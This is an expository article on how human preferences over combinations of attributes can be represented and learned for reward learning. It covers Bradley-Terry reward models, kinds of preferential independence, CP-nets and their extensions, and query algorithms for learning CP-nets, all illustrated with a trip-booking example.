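# Representing human preferences over combinations of attributes for reward learning

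## Why can preferences over many interacting attributes not be learned one outcome at a time?

Preference representation is the study of how to describe what a person wants in a form short enough for the person to supply and exact enough for a computer to use. It began in economics and in decision analysis, a discipline that helps people make complicated choices by breaking them into parts. AI developers became interested because many goals are hard to state as a formula, so a system meant to serve people has to learn what they want from their judgments. This is difficult when the options combine several features. A trip has a means of transport, a departure time and a price, and how much a traveller values one of these often depends on the others. The number of combinations also grows so fast as features are added that nobody could judge them all.

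The usual way to train an AI system on human judgments is reward learning. People compare pairs of outcomes, a computer fits a model of their preferences to their choices, and developers train or steer the system towards outcomes that score well under that model. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) applied this method to Atari games and simulated robots. Contractors watched pairs of video clips, each one to two seconds long, and picked the better clip. One neural network learned to predict a reward, a number for each moment of behaviour, that would account for their choices. Another learned by trial and error to maximise the predicted reward, and its behaviour supplied new clips to compare. The experiments with human feedback took between 30 minutes and five hours of people's time. Developers of language models later adopted the method,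 with people comparing written answers instead of clips. Lambert explains in the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that people are asked to compare answers because telling a good answer from a bad one is far easier than writing a good one.

### Outcomes and preferences

An attribute is one feature of an outcome that can take several values, and an outcome is a complete assignment of a value to every attribute. Take a software assistant that has to book a trip with three attributes: means of transport (train or plane), time of travel (night or day) and accommodation (bed or seat). There are eight outcomes:

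- night train with a bed
- night train with a seat
- day train with a bed
- day train with a seat
- night flight with a bed
- night flight with a seat
- day flight with a bed
- day flight with a seat

The traveller prefers the train to the plane. They would rather travel at night if they go by train, and during the day if they go by plane. They prefer a bed to a seat at night, and the reverse during the day.

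Each of these is a ceteris paribus preference, a preference between two values of an attribute with all other attributes fixed. *CP-nets* (Boutilier, Brafman and colleagues, 2004) uses an example from the philosopher Hansson, who told his wife that a round table is better than a square one. He meant that a round table is better than a square one of similar height, wood and price, not that any round table is better than any square one. Hansson thought that most preferences people express are of this kind.

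A preference relation describes a person's preferences over whole outcomes. Boutilier and colleagues use the standard definition, in which the relation is a complete ranking. For any two outcomes, the person either prefers one or finds them equally good, and these preferences never form a cycle. In practice, people sometimes find two outcomes incomparable, meaning they cannot rank them but would not call them equal either. Christiano and colleagues let their contractors mark pairs as incomparable and left those pairs out of the data.

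A utility is a number assigned to an outcome, higher for outcomes the person likes more. The numbers may represent only the order of preference, in which case 3, 2, 1 and 300, 2, 1 are equivalent, or the gaps between them may also represent strength of preference. An assistant that can book any of the eight trips for certain needs only the order, since it can book the best one. But suppose it can either book a seat on the day train now, or wait for a bed on the night train and risk having to book a seat on a night flight. The traveller prefers the night train to the day train and the day train to the flight, but this order isn't enough to decide whether to wait. The decision also depends on how much better the night train is than the day train, and how much worse the flight is.

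Economists measure the strength of a preference with gambles of this sort. Von Neumann and Morgenstern proved in 1947 that a person whose preferences over gambles satisfy a few axioms chooses as if maximizing expected utility. These axioms include being able to compare any two options and never having circular preferences, such as preferring A to B, B to C, and C to A. In *Lecture 8*, Lambert doubts that the people who label training data satisfy the axioms, since their preferences drift and depend on how a question is framed. That doubt is relevant to every numerical representation of preference, including the one most reward models are based on.

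### From comparisons to numbers

The most common bridge from comparisons to numbers is the Bradley-Terry model, which the statisticians Bradley and Terry published in 1952. It gives each outcome a reward $r$ and assumes that the chance of a person preferring outcome $A$ to outcome $B$ is a logistic function of the difference:

$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r(A) - r(B))}}$$

If the two rewards are equal, the predicted chance that the person picks $A$ is one half. If $A$'s reward is higher by 2, the chance is $1/(1 + e^{-2}) = 1/1.135$, or about 0.88. Christiano and colleagues compare the rewards to Elo ratings in chess, where the difference between two players' ratings predicts how often one beats the other. Only the difference matters, so rewards of 3 and 1 give the same prediction as 103 and 101. This is one reason why *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of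 deep learning, treats a reward model as a proxy rather than an absolute measure.

Researchers disagree about whether comparisons processed in this way reveal strength of preference. A single comparison gives only an order, but *ResponseRank* (2025) points out that larger differences in utility push the choice probabilities closer to 0 or 1, so the frequencies do contain information about strength. Whitfill and Slocum (2025), in *Beyond Ordinal Preferences*, reply with two cases. In one, an answer wins because its rival has an obvious spelling error; in the other, because its rival gives dangerous medical advice. People will choose the better answer nearly every time in both cases, so the Bradley-Terry model treats the two improvements as equally important. Whitfill and Slocum add that real datasets usually contain only one comparison per pair, which yields no frequency. This second objection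 seems weaker, because a fitted model pools evidence from similar pairs. The first is harder to answer, because even a million repetitions of each comparison would not show which improvement matters more.

Whitfill and Slocum also prove that no training method that uses only ordinal comparisons can always find the language model its developer would like best. In their example, one model wins on two of three prompts by 0.2 each, while the other avoids a critical medical error on the third, which is worth 100. Counting wins favours the first model, although the second is better overall. Zhao, Dai and Awasthi (2025), who name trip planning among the tasks that need human feedback, reach a similar conclusion in *The Limits of Preference Data for Post-Training*. Even with unlimited, noise-free comparisons made on demand, training can end far from the best attainable result.

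### The number of outcomes

A person can judge eight trips one by one, but $n$ yes-or-no attributes produce $2^n$ outcomes, which is 1,048,576 for 20 attributes. Contractors in the study by Christiano and colleagues took three to five seconds to answer an average query. At four seconds each, answering one query about every outcome would take a person 1,165 hours. A full ranking would need at least 19 million pairwise comparisons in the worst case, which is more than ten years of full-time work, and a twenty-first attribute would double the number of outcomes. Twenty is a realistic number of attributes. *Minimax regret based elicitation of generalized additive utilities* (Braziunas and Boutilier, 2007) models the choice of a rental car with 26 attributes of two to nine values each, which gives about 61 billion configurations.

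More money does not solve this problem. Lambert describes a contract for preference data worth roughly $500,000 as a smaller one, and no budget of that order buys billions of judgments. Regardless of budget, if the value of each outcome could be anything, we cannot infer anything about an eighth trip from a traveller's judgments of seven others. To learn from fewer answers than there are outcomes, we must assume that answers about some outcomes carry over to others.

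### Kinds of independence

Decision theorists state such assumptions as forms of independence. An attribute is preferentially independent of the rest if the person's order over its values stays the same whatever values the rest take. Write $x_1, x_2$ for two values of the attribute and $y_1, y_2$ for two settings of everything else, and let $\succsim$ mean "at least as good as". The condition is then

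$$x_1 y_1 \succsim x_2 y_1 \quad\text{if and only if}\quad x_1 y_2 \succsim x_2 y_2 .$$

If a car buyer prefers red to blue regardless of the number of doors and the engine, their colour preference is independent of those other attributes. Similarly, a traveller's preference for the train is independent of departure time and accommodation if they prefer it at any hour, in a bed or a seat.

Time of travel is not preferentially independent, because the traveller's preference for night reverses on a plane. But it meets a weaker condition, conditional preferential independence. An attribute is conditionally preferentially independent of one set of attributes, given another set, if the preference order over its values does not depend on the first set once the second is fixed. Given the means of transport, the traveller's preference between night and day is the same with a bed as with a seat. Boutilier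 and colleagues give a similar example, in which a diner wants white wine with fish soup and red with vegetable soup, whatever the main course.

Additive independence is much stronger, and concerns gambles. It holds if a person is indifferent between any two lotteries that give each value of each attribute the same probability, however the lotteries combine those values. Utility can then take the form of a sum with one term per attribute:

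$$u(x) = u_1(x_1) + u_2(x_2) + \dots + u_n(x_n).$$

Boutilier's course slides, *2534 Lecture 3*, give an example in which a car's colour, doors and engine have weights of 0.2, 0.3 and 0.5. A red two-door car with 280 horsepower scores 1.0, 1.0 and 0.7 on these attributes, so its utility is $0.2 + 0.3 + 0.35 = 0.85$.

The traveller has no such additive utility. With the accommodation fixed as a seat, consider two gambles, a coin toss between the night train and the day flight, and a coin toss between the day train and the night flight. Both give an even chance of train or plane and of night or day, so under additive independence the traveller would be indifferent between them. But the traveller prefers the night train to the day train and the day flight to the night flight, and so must prefer the first gamble. An additive utility has a single term for time of travel, so it cannot make night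 raise the score for trains and lower it for planes.

The weaker kinds of independence, however, do not settle trade-offs. Boutilier and colleagues give an example with two attributes that a person can judge separately. These judgments rank the combination of both better values first and the combination of both worse values last, but they do not rank the two mixed combinations against each other. The traveller's stated preferences likewise do not rank a day train with a bed against a day flight with a seat. The train is the better transport but has the worse accommodation, and only a further question can show which attribute matters more to the traveller.

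### What one can ask a person

The simplest question is a swap, which compares two outcomes that differ in exactly one attribute, such as "On a night train, would you rather have a bed or a seat?" Of the 28 pairs among the eight trips, 12 are swaps. Asking only about swaps can still require too many questions, because 20 yes-or-no attributes allow more than ten million of them. But if every attribute is preferentially independent of the rest, 20 answers, one for each attribute, are enough to determine the preference in every swap.

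Full outcomes can differ in any number of attributes, so comparing them can reveal trade-offs that swaps miss. But the person has to keep more in mind, and still only ranks the outcomes without saying how much they prefer one to another.

To measure the strength of a preference, decision analysts compare outcomes with lotteries. They give the best outcome a utility of 1 and the worst a utility of 0, then ask for the probability $p$ at which the person finds an outcome as good as a lottery with chance $p$ of the best and $1-p$ of the worst. The outcome's utility is then $p$, because that is the lottery's expected utility. Few people can name such a probability with confidence. An easier version fixes $p$ and asks for a yes or no: "Would you take a seat on the day train for certain, rather than a 60% chance of a bed on the night train and a 40% chance of a seat on the night flight?" A yes means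 the utility is at least 0.6. If each question halves the range of possible utilities, seven answers narrow it to less than 0.01. Braziunas and Boutilier still expect most users to find plain comparisons easier than these yes-or-no questions.

Preference strength can also be measured in money. Whitfill and Slocum asked labellers how much they would pay for the better of two answers and collected more than 25,000 such judgments. The labellers reported that each judgment took roughly 6 to 10% longer than a plain choice. However, irrelevant numbers can influence the prices people give. Boutilier describes an experiment in which business executives wrote down the last two digits of their social security numbers before bidding for wine and chocolate. Those with digits above 50 bid 60 to 120% more than those with digits below 50.

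Long descriptions also strain people. Braziunas and Boutilier cite a 1978 article by Green and Srinivasan for the rule that people can meaningfully compare outcomes with no more than five or six attributes. The rule comes from conjoint analysis, a survey method in which respondents judge profiles composed of several attributes and researchers infer how much each attribute counts. Later evidence suggests the limit is less strict. In *Beyond the breaking point?*, Bansak, Hainmueller and colleagues (2021) had Americans choose between hypothetical Senate candidates or hotel stays, and added up to 35 other attributes to four core ones. Respondents continued to use the core attributes consistently, and the predictive power of the attributes fell only modestly. But the researchers measured average effects across many people, and deliberately added attributes that respondents did not associate with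 the core ones. People can evidently find what they care about in a long profile, but weighing twenty attributes that alter one another's value is a different task, for which the limit of five or six may be more accurate.

### Expressiveness and elicitation cost

Ways of representing preferences can be compared by their expressiveness and the elicitation effort they require. Expressiveness is the range of preferences a representation can capture exactly. Elicitation effort is the number and difficulty of the questions people must answer before the representation is good enough to act on. A table with a separate utility for every outcome can represent any utility function, but for 20 yes-or-no attributes it has 1,048,576 entries. An additive utility for the same outcomes needs only about 20 numbers, but it cannot represent someone who prefers to travel at night when taking a train and during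 the day when flying. Between these extremes are conditional preference networks (CP-nets), which record preferences that hold all else being equal and the attributes they depend on, and generalized additive (GAI) utilities, which sum over small groups of attributes. Neural reward models instead fit a flexible function to comparisons, and training determines how an answer about one outcome generalizes to others.

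## What can a CP-net say about a person's preferences?

Boutilier and colleagues designed conditional preference networks, or CP-nets, for people who can easily tell which of two values they prefer but lack the patience or ability to put numbers on their preferences. A CP-net is a directed graph with one node for each attribute. If the value of one attribute affects which value of another the person prefers, an arrow runs from the first attribute, called the parent, to the second. Each attribute also has a conditional preference table, which ranks its values for every combination of its parents' values.

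In the trip example, transport has no parents, transport is the parent of time, and time is the parent of accommodation. The graph is a simple chain, and its three tables have five rows between them:

| Attribute | Value of the parent | Preference |
|---|---|---|
| Transport | (no parent) | train over plane |
| Time | train | night over day |
| Time | plane | day over night |
| Accommodation | night | bed over seat |
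| Accommodation | day | seat over bed |

Every row is a ceteris paribus statement. The first row settles the four swaps between train and plane, and the other four settle two each, which covers all twelve swaps among the eight trips. A ranking of the trips satisfies the CP-net if it agrees with every row. One trip dominates another if it ranks higher in every ranking that satisfies the CP-net.

The tables stay small as long as each attribute has few parents. With 20 yes-or-no attributes and at most two parents each, there are at most 80 rows to fill in or learn from a person's answers, compared with more than a million outcomes. But each further parent doubles the size of that attribute's table. Fargier and Mengin (2021) point out in *A Knowledge Compilation Map for Conditional Preference Statements-based Languages* that this happens even when the underlying rule is short. Suppose someone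 prefers one value of an attribute if ten other attributes all have their good values, and the other value otherwise. Eleven statements can express this rule, but the CP-net table needs 1,024 rows.

### From five rows to an order

An improving swap changes one attribute to a value that its table ranks higher, given the current values of its parents. Starting from a seat on the night flight, the traveller's table allows this sequence:

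1. Change the seat to a bed, because the traveller prefers a bed at night.
2. Change night to day, because they prefer to fly by day.
3. Change the bed to a seat, because they prefer a seat by day.
4. Change the plane to a train.
5. Change day to night, because they prefer the train at night.
6. Change the seat to a bed.

If the traveller prefers A to B and B to C, they prefer A to C, so each trip in this sequence dominates all the earlier ones. The sequence passes through seven of the eight trips and misses only the day train with a bed. That trip is better than the day flight with a bed, since the two differ only in transport, and worse than the day train with a seat. The whole order, from best to worst, is therefore:

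1. night train with a bed
2. night train with a seat
3. day train with a seat
4. day train with a bed, and day flight with a seat (in no fixed order)
5. day flight with a bed
6. night flight with a bed
7. night flight with a seat

Boutilier and colleagues derive the same preference order, with different labels, for a dinner of main course, soup and wine. Of the 28 pairs of trips, single swaps settle 12 and chains of swaps settle another 15.

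The only pair the CP-net doesn't order is the day train with a bed and the day flight with a seat. The only improving swap from the flight is to the day train with a seat, which is already better than the day train with a bed. The improving swaps from the day train with a bed lead to the day train with a seat or the night train with a bed, and both are already better than the flight. No sequence of improving swaps connects the two trips in either direction, and two complete rankings satisfy the CP-net, one for each way of ordering them.

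The reason is how a CP-net ranks violations of a person's preferences. In general, violating a parent's preference is worse than violating a child's, so transport matters more than time of travel even though the traveller never said so. For example, the day train with a seat violates only the time preference, and the day flight with a seat violates only the transport preference. These trips differ only in transport, so the train is preferred. In the open pair, however, the flight violates the transport preference, while the train violates two lower ones, time and accommodation. The five rows don't determine whether two lesser violations outweigh a greater one. The traveller may well have a firm opinion that the rows do not capture, which is different from judging the two trips incomparable.

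### Finding the best outcome

To find the best trip, the assistant goes through the attributes from parents to children and sets each to its best value given the values already chosen. It picks the train, then night because the trip is by train, then a bed because the trip is at night. If the traveller has to fly, the assistant keeps the plane fixed and picks day and then a seat.

This procedure, which Boutilier and colleagues call a forward sweep, works for any CP-net whose graph has no cycles. If we reset any trip's attributes in the same order, each reset either changes nothing or is an improving swap. The result is the same wherever we start, so the final trip dominates all the others. The sweep is fast because a later choice never affects an earlier one, so each attribute needs only one look-up.

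One early application used a physician's CP-net to lay out medical records on a screen. The CP-net covered six components, including a CT image, an X-ray and written notes. The physician preferred to hide the CT image and, when it was hidden, to show the X-ray with its segmentation. When a reader zoomed in on part of the CT image, the system kept that choice fixed and again chose the preferred options for the other components. It then showed the X-ray without segmentation and a summary of the notes.

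The sweep can handle a constraint that fixes an attribute's value, but not one that excludes combinations of values. Suppose the night trains are full and the day trains have only beds left. The assistant then has to compare the remaining trips. The two best are the day train with a bed and the day flight with a seat, and the CP-net does not rank one above the other.

### Comparing two outcomes

If the assistant only has to list trips in an order that doesn't contradict the CP-net, the task is still easy. To compare two trips, it finds each attribute on which they differ but for which they agree on all the attributes above it in the graph. If one trip has the better value on every such attribute, it can be listed first. With $n$ attributes, comparing two trips takes a number of steps proportional to $n$, and sorting $m$ trips takes on the order of $nm^2$ steps. In the open pair, transport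 is the only such attribute, so the day train with a bed comes first, though this doesn't show that the traveller prefers the train.

Discarding a trip because the traveller certainly prefers another requires proof that the other trip dominates it. In a CP-net without cycles, one outcome dominates another exactly when a sequence of improving swaps leads from the worse to the better. Finding that sequence can be hard, because some attributes may have to change and change back so that others can improve. Boutilier and colleagues give an example with a chain of five attributes, where two outcomes differ in only three of them but the only improving sequence between them takes nine swaps.

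The search for a sequence of improving swaps can also reach a dead end. In another example, a man prefers a black jacket to a white one and black trousers to white ones. He prefers a red shirt if the jacket and trousers match and a white shirt if they do not. A black jacket with white trousers and a white shirt is therefore better than a white jacket with white trousers and a red shirt, because he can get from the second outfit to the first by changing the jacket and then the shirt, and each change is an improvement. But if the search starts by changing the trousers to black, which is also an improvement, it cannot reach the first outfit, because no improving swap turns them white again.

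How hard the search is depends on the shape of the graph. For yes-or-no attributes, Boutilier and colleagues show the following:

- If the graph is a tree, in which each attribute has at most one parent, testing dominance takes a number of steps proportional to at most the square of the number of attributes.
- If the graph has no cycles even when one ignores the direction of the arrows, and the number of parents is limited, the time is still polynomial.
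- If there is at most one directed path between any two attributes, but cycles can appear once one ignores direction, the problem is NP-complete. No known method solves every case of such a problem in polynomial time.

The proof of the last result encodes a logical formula as a CP-net. Each variable in the formula becomes a pair of attributes, and each clause becomes an attribute that can improve only while those pairs represent truth values that make the clause true. An improving sequence between two particular outcomes then exists exactly when some choice of truth values makes the whole formula true. Deciding whether such a choice exists is a standard NP-hard problem, so dominance is NP-hard for acyclic CP-nets in general.

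Goldsmith, Lang and colleagues (2008) proved in *The Computational Complexity of Dominance and Consistency in CP-Nets* that the problem is PSPACE-complete if cycles are allowed. It is then as hard as any problem that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, and researchers believe that the hardest of these are harder than any problem in NP. Their proof treats improving swaps as actions in a planning problem, where each action has preconditions and the goal is to reach a certain state.

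These results concern the worst case, and they matter little for a trip with three attributes. For larger CP-nets, some shortcuts are safe. For example, if the attributes at the end of the order already match the target outcome, the search never needs to change them.

### Cycles and consistency

A CP-net is consistent if no outcome dominates itself. Every CP-net without cycles is consistent, and the proof shows how to build a ranking that satisfies it. We start with an attribute that has no parents and put all outcomes with its best value first, then all those with its second-best value, and so on. We then rank the outcomes within each group in the same way, using the remaining attributes. For the trip, this puts all four outcomes with a train above all four with a flight.

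A CP-net has a cycle when two attributes each affect the preference over the other. Goldsmith and colleagues describe a diner whose choice of wine depends on the dish, red with meat and white with fish, and whose choice of dish depends on the wine, meat with red and fish with white. These preferences are consistent, but no acyclic CP-net produces them. The forward sweep has no attribute to start from, and no outcome dominates either meat with red wine or fish with white.

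Other cycles are contradictory. Suppose the diner wanted the wine to suit the food but the food to clash with the wine. Starting with meat and red wine, they would change the meat to fish, the red wine to white, the fish back to meat, and the white wine back to red. They would prefer each new combination to the one before it, yet end up where they started. Checking a general CP-net for such contradictions is also PSPACE-complete.

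Researchers disagree about how much cycles matter. Boutilier and colleagues found it hard to think of natural examples in many domains, because a cycle implies that all its attributes are equally important. Goldsmith and colleagues consider acyclic CP-nets too limited even for some simple choices, and their dinner example is persuasive. Merging food and wine into a single attribute with four values removes the cycle, but the diner must then rank whole combinations, which a CP-net was meant to avoid.

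Indifference causes a related problem. A traveller might like trains and planes equally, but prefer night for trains and day for planes. With the accommodation fixed, the night train is better than the day train, which is as good as the day flight. The day flight is better than the night flight, which is as good as the night train, so the night train would have to be better than itself. The traveller presumably means that the time should suit the transport, but making transport a parent of time does not express that.

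### What the tables leave out

A CP-net doesn't represent how strongly a person prefers one option to another, so the assistant can't use it to decide whether to book the day train now or gamble on the night train. For this reason, UCP-nets, a numerical version of CP-nets, attach utilities to the rows of the preference tables.

CP-nets also can't express many trade-offs. Suppose a car buyer independently prefers red to blue and two doors to four, but would take a red four-door car over a blue two-door one. No CP-net can imply this last preference along with the rest of the order. Any sequence of improving swaps from the blue two-door car to the red four-door car would have to pass through either the red two-door car, which is the best, or the blue four-door car, which is the worst.

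A CP-net can determine a complete ranking only if each outcome differs from the next in exactly one attribute. A chain of two or more swaps would have to pass through an outcome ranked between the two it connects, but no outcome lies between consecutive ones. The CP-net leaves two of the trips unordered because they differ in both transport and accommodation, and no third trip lies between them.

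An acyclic CP-net also cannot represent an order in which a child attribute outweighs its parent. For example, a traveller might care most that the time suits the transport, and only then prefer the train. Leaving accommodation aside, they rank the night train first, then the day flight, the day train and the night flight. If transport is the parent of time and has no parents itself, the CP-net can only represent travellers who prefer the same means of transport by day and by night, but this traveller prefers the train at night and the plane by day. A cyclic CP-net can represent those two preferences, but it does not determine whether the night train is better than the day flight, or the day train better than the night flight. Fargier and Mengin use an order of exactly this form to show that no set of statements about one attribute at a time is enough to specify every order.

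Goldsmith and colleagues note that every ranking is compatible with some CP-net if cycles are allowed. So a CP-net need not contradict a person's preferences, but it may leave many of them undetermined.

### Adding importance and trade-offs

The most direct extension of CP-nets lets people state which attribute matters more. *On Graphical Modeling of Preference and Importance* (Brafman, Domshlak and Shimony, 2011) introduces this extension as TCP-nets, or trade-off-enhanced CP-nets. A person can state, for example, that they care more about how long a trip takes than about the airline. This means that, with everything else fixed, they accept any loss on the second attribute for an improvement on the first. Importance can also depend on a third attribute. In one of the paper's examples, a traveller on a daytime flight cares more about a stopover than about business class when flying KLM, but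 more about business class when flying British Airways.

If our traveller adds that transport matters more than accommodation, the day train with a bed beats the day flight with a seat, and the order is complete. Saying that accommodation always matters more would cause a contradiction, because the night flight with a bed would then beat the night train with a seat, and the five rows already imply the reverse. The traveller can consistently say that accommodation matters more by day, which puts the day flight with a seat ahead of the day train with a bed.

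That last statement also shows a drawback of the extension. Brafman and colleagues guarantee consistency only if a graph of all the dependencies has no cycles, whatever the values of the attributes that determine importance. Here, time determines whether accommodation outweighs transport, while transport already affects the preference about time, so the graph has a cycle. The statements happen to be consistent, but the guarantee does not cover them. A second drawback is that a plain statement of importance cannot limit how much of one attribute a person would give up for another. For example, someone might accept a slightly worse airline for a better departure time but refuse a much worse one.

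Conditional preference theories extend these statements by allowing some attributes to differ between the alternatives being compared. Fargier and Mengin give the example of someone who would rather go on holiday now than next month, whatever the destination and the means of transport. Saying that one value of an attribute is better regardless of ten other yes-or-no attributes takes one statement with this extension and 59,049 without it.

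Fargier and Mengin also consider a more general language, in which a statement can compare outcomes that differ in several attributes at once. In their example, a holidaymaker would rather fly to their second-choice city than drive to their favourite. Our traveller could likewise state that by day they prefer a plane with a seat to a train with a bed. This language can represent any order, since in the worst case one can list the pairs. But comparing two outcomes is then PSPACE-hard, and someone who has to list pairs loses the benefit of a compact representation.

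Unlike a CP-net, a lexicographic preference tree makes outcomes easy to compare. The most important attribute is at the root. The values of attributes higher in the tree can affect which attributes come below, their order of importance and the preferences over their values. To compare two outcomes, we go down the tree to the first attribute on which they differ and prefer the outcome with the better value there. This takes polynomial time. If every branch contains every attribute and every preference table is a strict ranking, the tree ranks all outcomes. For the trip, a tree with transport at the root, then time, then accommodation, reproduces the CP-net's order and puts the day train with a bed above the day flight with a seat.

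The drawback is that lower attributes can never compensate for a loss on a higher one. If a traveller has the same five preferences and would rather take the day flight with a seat, no tree with one attribute at each node can represent those preferences. Putting several attributes at one node removes this limit, but the person must then rank their combinations.

### CP-nets for ethical priorities

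Some researchers have proposed using CP-nets to keep AI systems within ethical limits. Loreggia, Rossi and Venable made an early proposal of this kind in *Modelling Ethical Theories Compactly*, because they held that decisions involving machines should agree with human moral values as well as achieve a goal. Rossi and Mattei (2018) reason in *Building Ethically Bounded AI* that ethical principles, like preferences, rank possible decisions by priority, so the same formalism might represent both. One CP-net would represent a person's preferences, and another would represent the ethical priorities.

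Rossi and Mattei describe a procedure with two thresholds. The system first measures the distance between two CP-nets, one for the person's preferences and one for the ethical priorities. If the distance is below the first threshold, the system follows the person's preferences alone. Otherwise, it goes down the person's preference order until it finds a decision whose distance from the ethical priorities is within the second threshold.

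The procedure needs a measure of distance. In *On the Distance Between CP-nets*, Loreggia, Mattei and colleagues (2018) start from the Kendall tau distance, which counts the pairs of outcomes that two rankings put in opposite orders. Because CP-nets leave some pairs unranked, they add a penalty of at least 0.5 and less than 1 for each pair that one CP-net ranks and the other does not. They then divide the total by the number of pairs that at least one of the CP-nets ranks. Computing this distance directly requires checking every pair of outcomes. Even deciding whether it is zero takes more than polynomial time, unless P equals NP.

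They therefore propose two approximations that use only the tables. The first requires an order of the attributes that puts parents before children in both CP-nets. It follows that order to extend each CP-net to a complete ranking, then calculates the share of pairs that the two rankings put in opposite orders. The second needs no common order. It gives more weight to a row that differs between the CP-nets if the row settles many swaps or many other attributes depend on that row's attribute.

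Loreggia and colleagues tested both approximations on randomly generated CP-nets, 1,000 for each size from two to nine yes-or-no attributes. With nine attributes, the exact distance took about 33 seconds to compute and the approximations about 27 milliseconds. They also checked how often the approximations misjudged which of two CP-nets was closer to a third. When the CP-nets shared an order of attributes, the first approximation was wrong in about 9% of cases and the second in about 13%. The approximations seem fast and fairly accurate, but the researchers used random CP-nets because they had too little real data, so we can't conclude anything about actual preferences or moral principles from these tests. *CPMetric* (2018) instead trains a neural network to estimate the same distance.

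*Preferences and Ethical Principles in Decision Making* (Loreggia, 2018) reports an experimental evaluation in which conforming to the ethical principles did not significantly reduce the quality of decisions, as judged by the person's own preferences. This is encouraging for users, who may not have to give up much of what they prefer. Whether the resulting decisions are ethical depends on whether a small distance means a small ethical disagreement.

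The trip shows why it may not. Suppose the five rows above represent the ethical priorities, and a traveller agrees with all of them except that they prefer the plane to the train. Under the first approximation, this disagreement reverses 16 of the 28 pairs, giving a distance of 0.57. Disagreeing only about accommodation, both at night and by day, reverses 4 pairs, giving a distance of 0.14. With a threshold of 0.2, the system would treat the second traveller's preferences as close enough and book a seat on the night train, although the ethical CP-net ranks the bed higher. The distance is small because accommodation comes last in the order of attributes, and it would be just as small if that attribute recorded whether the booking breaks the law.

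## How many answers does it take to learn a CP-net?

The CP-net for the trip has five rows, so the assistant could fill it in with five answers if it knew which attributes depend on which, but it usually doesn't. Koriche and Zanuttini (2010), in *Learning Conditional Preference Networks*, point out that a learner has to find the arrows as well as the rows. It may also have to find the few attributes that matter to a person among the thousands that describe a product.

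They study this problem as exact learning, in which the learner must end up with precisely the right network and the cost is the number of queries. There are two kinds of query:

- In a membership query, the learner picks two outcomes and asks whether the person prefers the first to the second. A "no" can mean that they prefer the second or that they cannot rank the two.
- In an equivalence query, the learner proposes a whole CP-net. The person either confirms it or gives a counterexample, which is a pair of outcomes that the network gets wrong.

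Few people could read a CP-net and look for mistakes, but an equivalence query can also model passive observation. A system predicts a person's choices from its current network until a choice contradicts it and serves as the counterexample. Koriche and Zanuttini imagine a household robot that lays out evening clothes for its owner. If she dislikes the outfit, she changes one item, which shows the robot a swap that its network predicted incorrectly.

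### Why observation alone can be too slow

Koriche and Zanuttini prove that no method can learn every acyclic CP-net from equivalence queries alone if the number of queries must be polynomial in the number of attributes and the size of the network. This is true even if every counterexample is a swap.

The proof uses an attribute with many possible parents. Suppose a person prefers the first value of this attribute only if ten others all have their good values. These ten could be any of 1,024 attributes, so there are about $3 \times 10^{23}$ possible sets. Suppose the learner's proposed table for the attribute has at most a million rows. If the table never ranks the first value higher, the person can give a counterexample in which all 1,024 attributes have good values, which rules out no sets. If the table sometimes ranks the first value higher, there is a counterexample in which only twenty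 of the 1,024 have good values. This rules out only the 184,756 sets of ten that lie within those twenty. At that rate, the learner could need more than $10^{18}$ counterexamples.

This is a worst case, in which every counterexample is as unhelpful as possible. Real choices may be more informative, but the learner cannot make them so because it cannot choose what it observes.

### How a counterexample reveals a parent

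If the learner can also use membership queries, Koriche and Zanuttini's algorithm learns any acyclic CP-net over $n$ yes-or-no attributes with at most $r + e + 1$ equivalence queries and $e \lceil \log_2 n \rceil$ membership queries, where $r$ is the number of rows and $e$ the number of arrows. For the person with ten parents among 1,024 attributes, that is at most 1,045 equivalence queries and 110 membership queries. The membership queries are all swaps, so they are easy to answer.

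The algorithm starts with an empty network. When a counterexample concerns a preference that no row covers, the algorithm adds a row and stores the preferred outcome with it. When a counterexample contradicts an existing row, that row's attribute must have a parent that the network lacks. The algorithm finds this parent by comparing the counterexample with the outcome stored for that row.

On the trip, it could go as follows. The first three counterexamples each add a row, and the assistant stores the night train with a bed for all three:

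1. The traveller prefers the night train with a bed to the night flight with a bed. The assistant adds "train over plane".
2. They prefer the night train with a bed to the day train with a bed. The assistant adds "night over day".
3. They prefer the night train with a bed to the night train with a seat. The assistant adds "bed over seat".

The assistant would now book the right trip if all eight were available, but two of its three rows are too general. It learns this only when the traveller has to fly.

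In the fourth counterexample, the traveller prefers the day flight with a seat to the night flight with a seat, which contradicts "night over day". The stored trip was by train and had a bed, so transport or accommodation must affect the preference about time. The assistant changes only the transport and asks, "On a train with a seat, would you rather travel at night than during the day?" The traveller says yes. Changing the plane to a train reversed the preference, so transport is a parent of time. The assistant restricts the "night over day" row to trains and adds "day over night" for planes.

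Fifth, the traveller prefers a seat to a bed on the day flight, which contradicts "bed over seat". This flight differs from the stored trip in transport and time. The assistant again changes the transport first and asks, "On a day train, would you rather have a bed than a seat?" The traveller says no. Changing the transport did not reverse the preference, so the parent must be time. The algorithm as written also asks about the night train, though the assistant already has that answer. The assistant now has all five rows, and the traveller confirms its sixth proposal.

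The whole process takes six equivalence queries and three membership queries, within the guaranteed limits of eight and four. With more attributes, the assistant changes half of the differing ones at a time. If the preference reverses, that half contains a parent; otherwise, the other half does. Each answer halves the candidates, so finding one parent among 1,000 attributes takes at most ten questions. If the booking site recorded 1,000 yes-or-no attributes and only the same three mattered, the limits would be eight equivalence queries and 20 membership queries.

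Koriche and Zanuttini call such a method attribute-efficient because the number of queries depends mainly on the size of the network and grows only logarithmically with the number of attributes. But the network can be large, since a table may need far more rows than a short form of the same rule. Koriche and Zanuttini show that learning the short form, for tables that may have gaps, is at least as hard as learning arbitrary logical formulas written as a list of alternative conditions. When they wrote, it was a long-standing open question whether such formulas could be learned with a reasonable number of queries.

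### Asking only about swaps

Alanazi, Mouhoub and Zilles (2018), in *The Complexity of Learning of Acyclic Conditional Preference Networks*, doubt that equivalence queries make sense for people. The only real uses they know of are those where a program checks the proposal, as in software verification. They also object to using observation as a substitute, because a shopping system tries to guess the best product, not a customer's preference between any two products. The trip example supports this objection, because an assistant that always books the night train with a bed gets no counterexample about flights until the trains are full.

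They therefore give algorithms that use membership queries alone. The simplest handles networks where each attribute has at most one parent and every table is complete. For each attribute, the learner asks about two swaps of its value, with every other attribute set differently in the second swap than in the first. If the answers agree, the attribute has no parent. If they differ, the learner finds the parent by halving the candidates, as before.

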